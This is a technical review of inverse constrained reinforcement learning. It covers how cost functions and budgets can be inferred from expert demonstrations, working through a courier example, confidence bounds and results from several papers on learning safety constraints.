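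Within one set of dynamics, the tube can be more useful than the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the tube to train a safety filter, which changes a planned control as little as possible while keeping the system in states where it can remain safe. Training requires examples labelled safe or unsafe, and any state from which a crash is unavoidable must be labelled unsafe. A learned constraint can supply these labels.

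On a simulated car, the resulting filter had a collision rate of 1.8% and a success rate of 97.6%, compared with 0.3% and 99.6% for a filter trained on the correct labels. A simulated quadrotor using the resulting filter collided in 17.1% of runs, against 1.5% with the correct labels. A slower version of the algorithm, which retrained the filter in every round, reduced the 17.1% to 9.3%. Two earlier methods that learn such filters from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75%. The results were sensitive to the score above which the algorithm labelled a state unsafe, and the best value differed between tasks.

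Problems arise when a constraint learned from one vehicle is applied to another. If the van with weak brakes supplies the demonstrations, the van with strong brakes will keep 20 metres from the gate when 10 would be enough. In other cases, the more agile vehicle may have no route that satisfies the learned constraint.

The definitions used by Qadri and colleagues do not support their conclusion that a constraint transferred from strong brakes to weak ones is also too cautious unless the first vehicle is agile enough to avoid every failure. If the less agile vehicle can stay safe from its current state, it can follow a path that never enters its own tube. The more agile vehicle's tube lies inside that one, so the path also satisfies the learned constraint. The van with weak brakes can therefore obey the 10-metre constraint by braking from 20 metres, as it would have to do anyway. To do this,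 the agent must plan ahead with the right model of its own brakes, because it will brake too late if it waits until it reaches the forbidden region.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint for each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The resulting forbidden set can be no smaller than the tube of the most agile vehicle. For the two vans, it would still forbid being within 10 metres of the gate at 10 metres per second. The method also makes some errors more dangerous, because the combined constraint allows a state if even one learned constraint wrongly allows it.

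Collecting demonstrations from many vehicles is expensive. Ordinary IRL has the same problem, because learning a reward that transfers to any dynamics also requires experts in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing where to ask for the next one. The method first tries each available dynamics in turn, then picks those that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The transferred reward becomes more accurate with more demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics are available. These guarantees cover rewards, so a similar method for constraints would need its own proof.

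## How can a budget be estimated from demonstrations?

A cost function learned in one task can limit an agent in another only if someone supplies a budget in the same units. That budget is easiest to estimate when the observer already knows the cost function.

### Average cost and the binding test

An expert who obeys a limit on expected cost has $J_c(\pi_E) \le b$, so the expert's average cost is a lower bound on the budget. If the constraint binds, the two are equal by complementary slackness. Kim and colleagues' three-player game uses the expert's average cost in place of the budget.

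An observer who knows the reward as well can check whether the constraint binds. Let $\pi_0$ be a policy that earns the most when there is no budget. If an optimal expert earns less than $\pi_0$, the expert must be using the whole budget. If some budget were left over, the expert could follow $\pi_0$ on a small share $\varepsilon$ of runs and its usual policy on the rest. This would change the average reward by

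$$\varepsilon\,\big(J_r(\pi_0) - J_r(\pi_E)\big) > 0$$

and the average cost by $\varepsilon\,(J_c(\pi_0) - J_c(\pi_E))$, which fits into the unused budget if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The expert would have missed an improvement, which an optimal expert cannot do. The courier earns 7 with 25% fast trips and could earn 10 without a limit, so the courier's budget is exactly 0.25.

If the objective has an entropy bonus, the comparison must include it. At entropy weight 1, the courier's objective is 7.56 at 25% fast trips and 10.02 at the unconstrained optimum. The argument still works because the bonus is a concave function of the occupancy measure, so the bonus of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their bonuses.

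If the expert does as well as $\pi_0$, the observer learns only the lower bound on the budget. A courier who always takes the fast route could have a budget of 1 or of 100.

No such test exists in a single environment if the reward is unknown, because the courier's 25% could then reflect a preference for the slow route instead of a limit. Every budget from 0.25 upwards therefore fits the record. Records from several tasks can still help. If couriers with very different jobs all stop at 25%, a shared limit is a more plausible explanation than preferences that happen to coincide.

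### How precise the estimate is

A record of 200 independent trips, 50 of them fast, gives an estimate of 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that is valid for any distribution of costs within a known range. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and $C$, the average over $n$ runs is within

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 200 trips and 95% confidence the margin is 0.096, so the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.35. An interval based on the normal distribution is narrower, from 0.19 to 0.31, but only approximately valid.

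With entropy weight 1, the same record again gives the multiplier of 5.10, and the ends of the Hoeffding interval correspond to multipliers of 5.70 and 4.64. Calculating a multiplier requires the exact difference in reward between the routes, and an error of 0.5 in that difference shifts the multiplier by 0.5. Estimating the budget requires only a rough idea of the rewards, enough to show that an unconstrained courier would take the fast route far more than 25% of the time. Beyond that, the estimate depends only on the count of fast trips.

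If the constraint may be slack, the upper end of the interval does not bound the budget. A one-sided version of the inequality then gives a lower bound of 0.16 on the budget with 95% confidence.

The test for whether the budget binds becomes unreliable when the budget barely restricts the courier. With a budget of 0.97, the courier would make about 194 fast trips in 200. An unconstrained courier with entropy weight 1 would make 196 on average, and 194 or fewer about 15% of the time. An observer who counted 194 fast trips therefore could not tell whether the budget was 0.97 or much larger.

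Estimating the budget takes far more data when costs are rare and large. Suppose a courier with a budget of 0.25 always takes the fast route, which has a cost of 25 on one trip in a hundred. The range $C$ is 25, so 200 trips give a margin of 2.4, almost ten times the budget. Such records would contain no trip with a cost 13% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 115,000 trips, compared with 185 when costs are 0 or 1.

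### Experts who cannot randomise

The binding test relies on mixing two policies. If we add a medium route with reward 9 and cost 0.4 and leave out entropy, a courier who always takes it earns 9, which is less than 10. If the courier may randomise, the budget must be 0.4, because the courier would have used any spare budget for some fast trips.

If the courier has to choose one route and keep to it, the next better option is "always fast", which costs 1. The budget could then be anything from 0.4 up to, but not including, 1. In general, an optimal expert who is restricted to some set of policies has a budget in the range

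$$J_c(\pi_E) \;\le\; b \;<\; \min\{J_c(\pi) : J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi_E)\},$$

where the minimum is over the policies in that set. A richer set of policies narrows the range. A courier who draws up a fixed schedule for every ten trips could replace one medium trip with a fast one, which would raise the average cost by 0.06. If all ten trips on the schedule are medium, the budget is at least 0.40 and less than 0.46.

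### Several experts and other kinds of limit

When several experts share one budget, the best estimate is the largest of their average costs. Each average cost is a lower bound on the budget, and the largest is exact if at least one expert uses the whole budget. For example, three couriers with a budget of 0.25, entropy weight 1 and fast-route rewards of 10, 8 and 4 take the fast route on 25%, 25% and 12% of trips. Averaging all three gives 0.21, which is too low because the third courier doesn't need the whole budget.

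In a finite record, however, the largest average tends to be too high. If twenty couriers each have a true share of 25% and make 200 trips, the highest observed share will typically be about 31%. An observer who knows the rewards can avoid this by using the binding test to identify the couriers at the limit and averaging over all their trips.

The right statistic also depends on what the limit governs. An average suits a limit on expected cost. If the limit applies to every run, each run's cost is a lower bound on the budget, so the observer should use the largest. If the limit allows a violation on at most 10% of runs, the 90th percentile is a lower bound. Three couriers who each make four trips a week show how far apart these can be:

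| Fast trips in a week | Average weekly cost | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each trip fast with probability 25% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All four with probability 25%, otherwise none | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The figures assume a very long record. A maximum can take a long time to appear. The second courier, for example, has only an 18% chance of having at least one week with four fast trips in a given year. The maximum is also sensitive to mistakes. One careless week with four fast trips would raise the first courier's estimated per-run budget from 1 to 4, but the average over 50 weeks only to 1.06.

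### What remains of the budget when the cost is unknown

Multiplying a cost and its budget by the same positive number leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged. For example, "at most 0.25 when a fast trip costs 1" is the same constraint as "at most 1 when a fast trip costs 4". Demonstrations can therefore determine only the ratio of the budget to the cost. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) simplify the problem by fixing the budget at a chosen value and learning only the cost. They note that nothing is lost as long as the learned cost can take any value.

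Rescaling cannot turn a budget of zero into a positive one, so the observer still has to choose between a hard and a soft constraint. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard if the budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, and soft if the budget is higher. This definition does not depend on where the cost scale starts.

Demonstrations can sometimes settle this choice. If the expert never makes mistakes, a single costly act rules out a ban. The absence of costly acts is weaker evidence. If all 200 observed trips are slow, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of fast trips is about 1.5%, so the data are consistent with both a ban and a budget of 0.01.

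### Fixing the budget and learning the cost

Gaurav and colleagues' method alternates between two problems. The first finds the policy with the highest reward whose learned cost is within the budget, and adds it to a collection. The second changes the cost function to maximise the cost of the policies in the collection, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. A policy that earns more reward than the expert thus comes to exceed the budget, and the two steps repeat until only the expert's behaviour is left.

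They prove that this procedure ends at the expert's policy if there are finitely many policies, rewards are non-negative and no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. The last assumption is strong. It fails for a courier with slow, medium and fast routes, who can earn 7.875 by mixing slow with either medium or fast, so the theorem does not apply there.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the learned cost is the true one. Its proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, which in effect forbids earning more reward than the expert. Such a cost reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original task, but it is unrelated to the harm the constraint was meant to limit.

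The practical version replaces the collection's cheapest policy with a weighted mixture of all its policies, which gives up the guarantee. It learns the cost $c$ by minimising

$$-J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) + \kappa\,\max\{0,\; J_c(\pi_E) - b\}.$$

The first term raises the cost of the mixture. The second penalizes the algorithm when the expert exceeds the budget, with a weight $\kappa$. Gaurav and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 15 after finding 1.5 too small. They avoided a Lagrange multiplier for this step because it oscillated in their tests. They also give more weight to trajectories that look unlike the expert's, since raising and lowering the cost of the same behaviour slows learning.

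The neural network that represents the cost can output only values between 0 and 1, so the condition for fixing the budget freely does not hold. With the courier's 25% fast trips and a fixed budget of 0.1, the network can assign a cost of 0.4 to the fast route and 0 to the slow one, which is right up to scale. With a fixed budget of 0.5, the fast route would need a cost of 2. The network can instead fit the data by assigning a cost of 1 to the fast route and 1/3 to the slow route, because

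$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac13 = 0.5.$$

Slow trips now appear harmful, which can lead the courier to exceed the real budget in a new task. If the courier could also decline trips at no cost and the fast reward rose to 30, the best policy under the learned constraint would be to make half the trips fast and decline the rest. The true cost of that policy would be 0.5, twice the real budget.

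Gaurav and colleagues found a similar effect in their own tests of the method when they raised the fixed budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on two small grids. The learned cost function marked more of the grid as costly, and its error increased.

In their main simulations, they compared the learned cost with the true one. The table gives the mean squared error for their method, for a penalty method in the style of GAIL and for the method of Anwar and colleagues:

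| Task | Budget | Gaurav and colleagues | Penalty method | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Grid B | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Cart and pole, keep right | 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Cart and pole, stay in the middle | 30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Ant robot | 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Half-cheetah robot | 15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Their method had the lowest error on every task. Its policies matched the expert's behaviour best on five of the six tasks, though in some cases the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. On the half-cheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method imitated the expert better despite its worse cost function.

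However, these results do not show that the method can estimate a budget. Gaurav and colleagues gave the learner the same budget that they had used to limit the expert's true cost in the demonstrations. For the cart and the robots, they chose the budget by trying two values per task. They also ran the method of Anwar and colleagues with its usual budget of zero. No policy could have met that budget in the cart tasks, because the cart can start inside the costly region. This may explain part of the gap.

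For the grids, the budget was set to 0.99 so that entering one forbidden cell, at a cost of 1, would exceed it. This rules out forbidden cells only for an agent that does the same thing on every run, because the budget limits average cost. An agent that randomises could enter one forbidden cell on 99% of runs and still stay within the budget.

Some randomness in the environment improved the results. When the agent in Grid A slipped in a random direction on 10% of moves, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the demonstrations covered more cells. When it slipped on half of all moves, the error was 0.08 again.

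Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of real motorway drivers, with a budget of 0.1. At 40 metres per second, the learned constraint required a gap of about 125 to 150 metres to the car in front, compared with 160 to 180 metres for the other two methods. Nobody knows the drivers' true cost function, so we can't tell which range is more accurate. A different budget might also have produced a different gap.

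### Methods that presuppose a ban

Another approach keeps the budget at or just above zero and adjusts how readily the algorithm forbids behavior. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level. The algorithm then looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

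A neural network compares each trajectory with the demonstrations and outputs a probability distribution over how acceptable it is, from 0 to 1. The algorithm uses a low percentile of this distribution as the trajectory's score, the 30th for 70% confidence and the 10th for 90%. For instance, a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 has a mean of 0.80, a 30th percentile of 0.75 and a 10th percentile of 0.63. With ten times as much evidence, the parameters could be 80 and 20, and the score at 90% confidence would rise to 0.75. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence.

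Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the five benchmark robot tasks, with added noise, and on two driving tasks. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% on all the robot tasks except the pendulum. On the walker task with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, and the violation rate ended below 20% in each case. A user can therefore keep collecting demonstrations until the policy's reward is high enough.

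They take the low violation rates as a sign that the confidence level is accurate, but the rates don't establish this. If a constraint is strict enough 70% of the time and the agent obeys it, violations should stay below 30%. However, a constraint that was slightly too loose every time could also lead to violations on only 20% of runs.

The method does not estimate a positive budget. The paper describes the constraints as soft, but for the robot tasks it keeps only expert trajectories without violations. Raising the confidence level makes the agent more cautious, much as a smaller budget would, but that level measures uncertainty about the constraint, not how much harm it allows.

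*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "threshold" in yet another sense. It considers experts who have different preferences but the same forbidden states. Its algorithm sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns a reward for each group, and then forbids unvisited states one at a time. It stops when forbidding another state would raise the average log-likelihood of a demonstration by no more than a set threshold.

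This threshold is a standard of evidence, not a limit on cost. If a share $q$ of the predicted trajectories pass through a state that no expert visited, forbidding that state multiplies the probability of every demonstration by $1/(1-q)$. With a single group of experts, the gain is

$$-\ln(1-q).$$

A threshold of 0.05 therefore lets the algorithm forbid states that more than about 5% of predicted trajectories would visit. A threshold of 2, the highest that Shah and colleagues tried, requires more than 86%. As one would expect, the threshold of 2 gave the lowest rate of false alarms on a five-by-five grid, but that rate does not count forbidden states that the algorithm misses.

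In an example with one expert who prefers grass and another who prefers rocks, the algorithm found the forbidden water cells but also forbade several harmless cells that neither expert had visited. Its mean squared error on the five-by-five grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Modelling different preferences does not seem to explain this advantage. In a further test on 50 random datasets, the error averaged 0.027 for a version with only one group and 0.023 for the version with two, a difference well within the variation between datasets.

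Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer soft constraints, such as a speed limit that drivers occasionally break. As with Scobee and Sastry's method, one fast trip would stop it from inferring any limit on the fast route.

### Inferring a limit from the conditions for an optimum

The binding test has a counterpart in control theory. In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) study systems with known linear dynamics and a known quadratic objective. The unknown limits have the form $c^\top x_t \le d$ at every step, where $x_t$ is the state, $c$ is a vector of coefficients and $d$ corresponds to the budget.

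They start from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution under constraints has to satisfy. A one-dimensional example shows how these conditions can reveal a limit. An expert wants to be at position 1 and so minimises $(x-1)^2$, but stops at 0.9. Two of the conditions are

$$2(x-1) + \lambda c = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,(cx - d) = 0.$$

The first condition gives $\lambda c = 0.2$, so the multiplier is positive. By the second condition, the expert must be at the limit, so $d/c = 0.9$. The scale of $c$ and $d$ remains unknown, but it does not affect the limit. If the expert had stopped at 1, the multiplier would be zero and the limit could be any value from 1 upwards.

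With $n$-dimensional states, an observer who knows when the expert was at the limit can recover $c$ and $d$ up to scale from $n$ linearly independent states at the limit. In two dimensions, this means drawing a line through two points. The calculation sets $d$ to an arbitrary nonzero value, so it cannot represent a limit that passes through the origin, but shifting the coordinates would avoid that problem.

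Usually the observer does not know when the expert was at the limit. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li minimise the KKT residual, the sum of squared errors in the two conditions above, while requiring the demonstrations to obey the limit and the multipliers to be non-negative. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best multipliers for the current limit and the best limit for the current multipliers. Each step is a least-squares problem, and the algorithm converges, though not necessarily to the best solution. If the number of limits is also unknown, the algorithm adds one at a time until the residual barely falls.

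They tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task with two limits. Ten demonstrations gave more accurate limits than one, with and without noise. An earlier method marks rectangular regions around the demonstrations as safe. Their method recognised much more of the permitted area than this one did, with a similar rate of unsafe errors. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that followed its planned path only approximately, so the demonstrations were not quite optimal.

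These limits apply to every state along a path, so they give many conditions, and the expert may reach the limit at several points. A limit on expected cost gives only one complementary slackness condition for the whole policy. If the cost is known and the multiplier is positive, that condition implies $b = J_c(\pi_E)$, the estimate from the binding test.

### Safety without estimating the cost or the budget

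An observer can sometimes find safe behaviour without knowing the cost, the budget or the experts' rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, rely on the fact that costs average when policies are mixed. If policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ all keep to the budget, a mixture with weights $w_i$ has an expected cost of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,J_c(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,b \;=\; b.$$

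The same holds for any number of constraints. The CoCoRL method represents each expert by its average discounted features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and assumes that the costs are weighted sums of these features. It then takes the convex hull of these points, the set of all their weighted averages. Any policy whose features fall inside the hull is safe. The sides of the hull serve as linear constraints, so a standard CMDP algorithm can find the best policy inside the hull for a new reward.

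If two couriers take the fast route on 10% and 25% of trips, the hull contains every share from 10% to 25%. Its upper end is the largest average cost, which matches the earlier estimate. The hull excludes a courier who never takes the fast route, because an observer who does not know the cost cannot rule out that slow trips are the harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

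The experts must be safe, but they need not be optimal. If they are optimal for varied linear rewards, the hull eventually contains an optimal policy for every new reward drawn from the same distribution. This may take many experts. If the true safe set has ten corners, the bound guarantees finding an optimal policy with 95% probability only after 1,057 demonstrated policies.

A finite number of runs per expert adds an error to each corner of the hull. For $d$ features, $n$ constraints and $k$ experts, Lindner and colleagues give a bound of $d\ln(nk/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$ runs per expert to keep overspending below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. This seems too low for discount factors close to 1, because total costs can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$ and Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. For one constraint, 20 experts, an error of 0.1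 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives 300 runs per expert in a one-step task and 30,000 with a discount factor of 0.9.

The experiments compared CoCoRL with three IRL methods. One learned a separate reward for each expert and added their average to the new task's reward. Another split each expert's reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third was given the experts' true rewards, which CoCoRL did not have, and learned only a shared penalty.

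On ten-by-ten grids with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of the cells, CoCoRL's policies were safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of experts grew. They remained safe with new goals and after a change in the dynamics. None of the IRL methods reliably learned safe policies, even in the original setting. Lindner and colleagues also tested an agent that copied the best of the experts' policies for the new reward. This agent matched CoCoRL until the dynamics changed, then became unsafe. A copied policy's average features can change with the dynamics, whereas CoCoRL looks for a policy whose features under the new dynamics are inside the hull.

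The second test was a simulated road junction. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right, and then had to drive straight on. It drove safely and, with about 200 demonstrations, earned high rewards. When the optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The IRL agents usually avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. They had more violations when the reward changed, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to a penalty of the wrong size.

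The courier with a budget showed the same problem, since no single penalty fitted the records from two different rewards. Lindner and colleagues prove that a shared penalty may not exist even when the rewards are known. However, all three IRL methods in the comparison add what they learned to the reward, and none learns a cost by IRL and then enforces it with a budget.

### Mistaken and cautious experts

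The binding test assumes that the expert is optimal, so mistakes can look like a constraint. A courier who has no limit but takes the slow route by mistake on 30% of trips earns 8.8 instead of 10. An observer using the test would infer a budget of 0.7. Gaurav and colleagues similarly expect their method to learn a constraint under which a suboptimal expert's mistakes are optimal. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues assume that the experts are infallible.

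Some of an expert's mistakes are easy to detect, because an optimal expert satisfies $J_r(\pi_E) = V(J_c(\pi_E))$, meaning that it earns the highest reward possible at its cost. If a courier has only a slow and a fast route, every mixture of the two meets this condition, so the check can't detect mistakes. If a medium route is also available, the highest reward possible at a cost of 0.25 is 7.875. A courier who mixes only slow and fast trips earns 7 at that cost, so no budget alone can explain the behaviour.

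A change in the reward can also help distinguish a budget from mistakes. If the slow route became the better one, a courier with a budget of 0.7 and no entropy bonus would stop taking the fast route, while a courier who picks the wrong route on 30% of trips would still take the fast route 30% of the time.

An observer who can say how far from optimal the expert might be can allow for small mistakes. If the courier obeys the budget and earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the budget permits, then $6 + 4b \le 7 + \varepsilon$, so

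$$0.25 \;\le\; b \;\le\; 0.25 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the budget is between 0.25 and 0.35. The width of this interval is $\varepsilon$ divided by the multiplier, or $0.4/4 = 0.1$. When the multiplier is small, extra budget adds little reward, so even a slightly suboptimal expert may leave much of the budget unused.

If the expert sometimes exceeds the budget by mistake, the lower bound fails too. For example, if a courier with a budget of 0.25 loses count and makes 30% of trips fast, the observer would allow 0.30. CoCoRL has the same weakness, because one unsafe expert can enlarge the hull. Experts who are safe but suboptimal only make the hull smaller than it needs to be.

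Cautious experts cause the opposite error. A courier with a budget of 0.25 who aims for 0.20 to be safe gives up reward, so the binding test suggests a budget of 0.20. This courier behaves the same as one who has a budget of 0.20 and uses all of it. The 0.20 estimate is right for predicting what the courier will do in similar circumstances. As a limit for another agent, it is safe but stricter than necessary.

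An observer who knows why the courier keeps a margin may be able to recover the true budget. Suppose an employer checks the share of fast trips over a fixed period, and the courier accepts a 5% chance of exceeding 25%. If the employer checks every 100 trips, the courier should aim for about 19%. Over 1,000 trips, the share varies less by chance, so the courier can aim for about 23%. An observer with records from both arrangements would see the share rise towards 25% as the period gets longer, whereas a courier with a true budget of 0.19 and no margin would stay at 19%.
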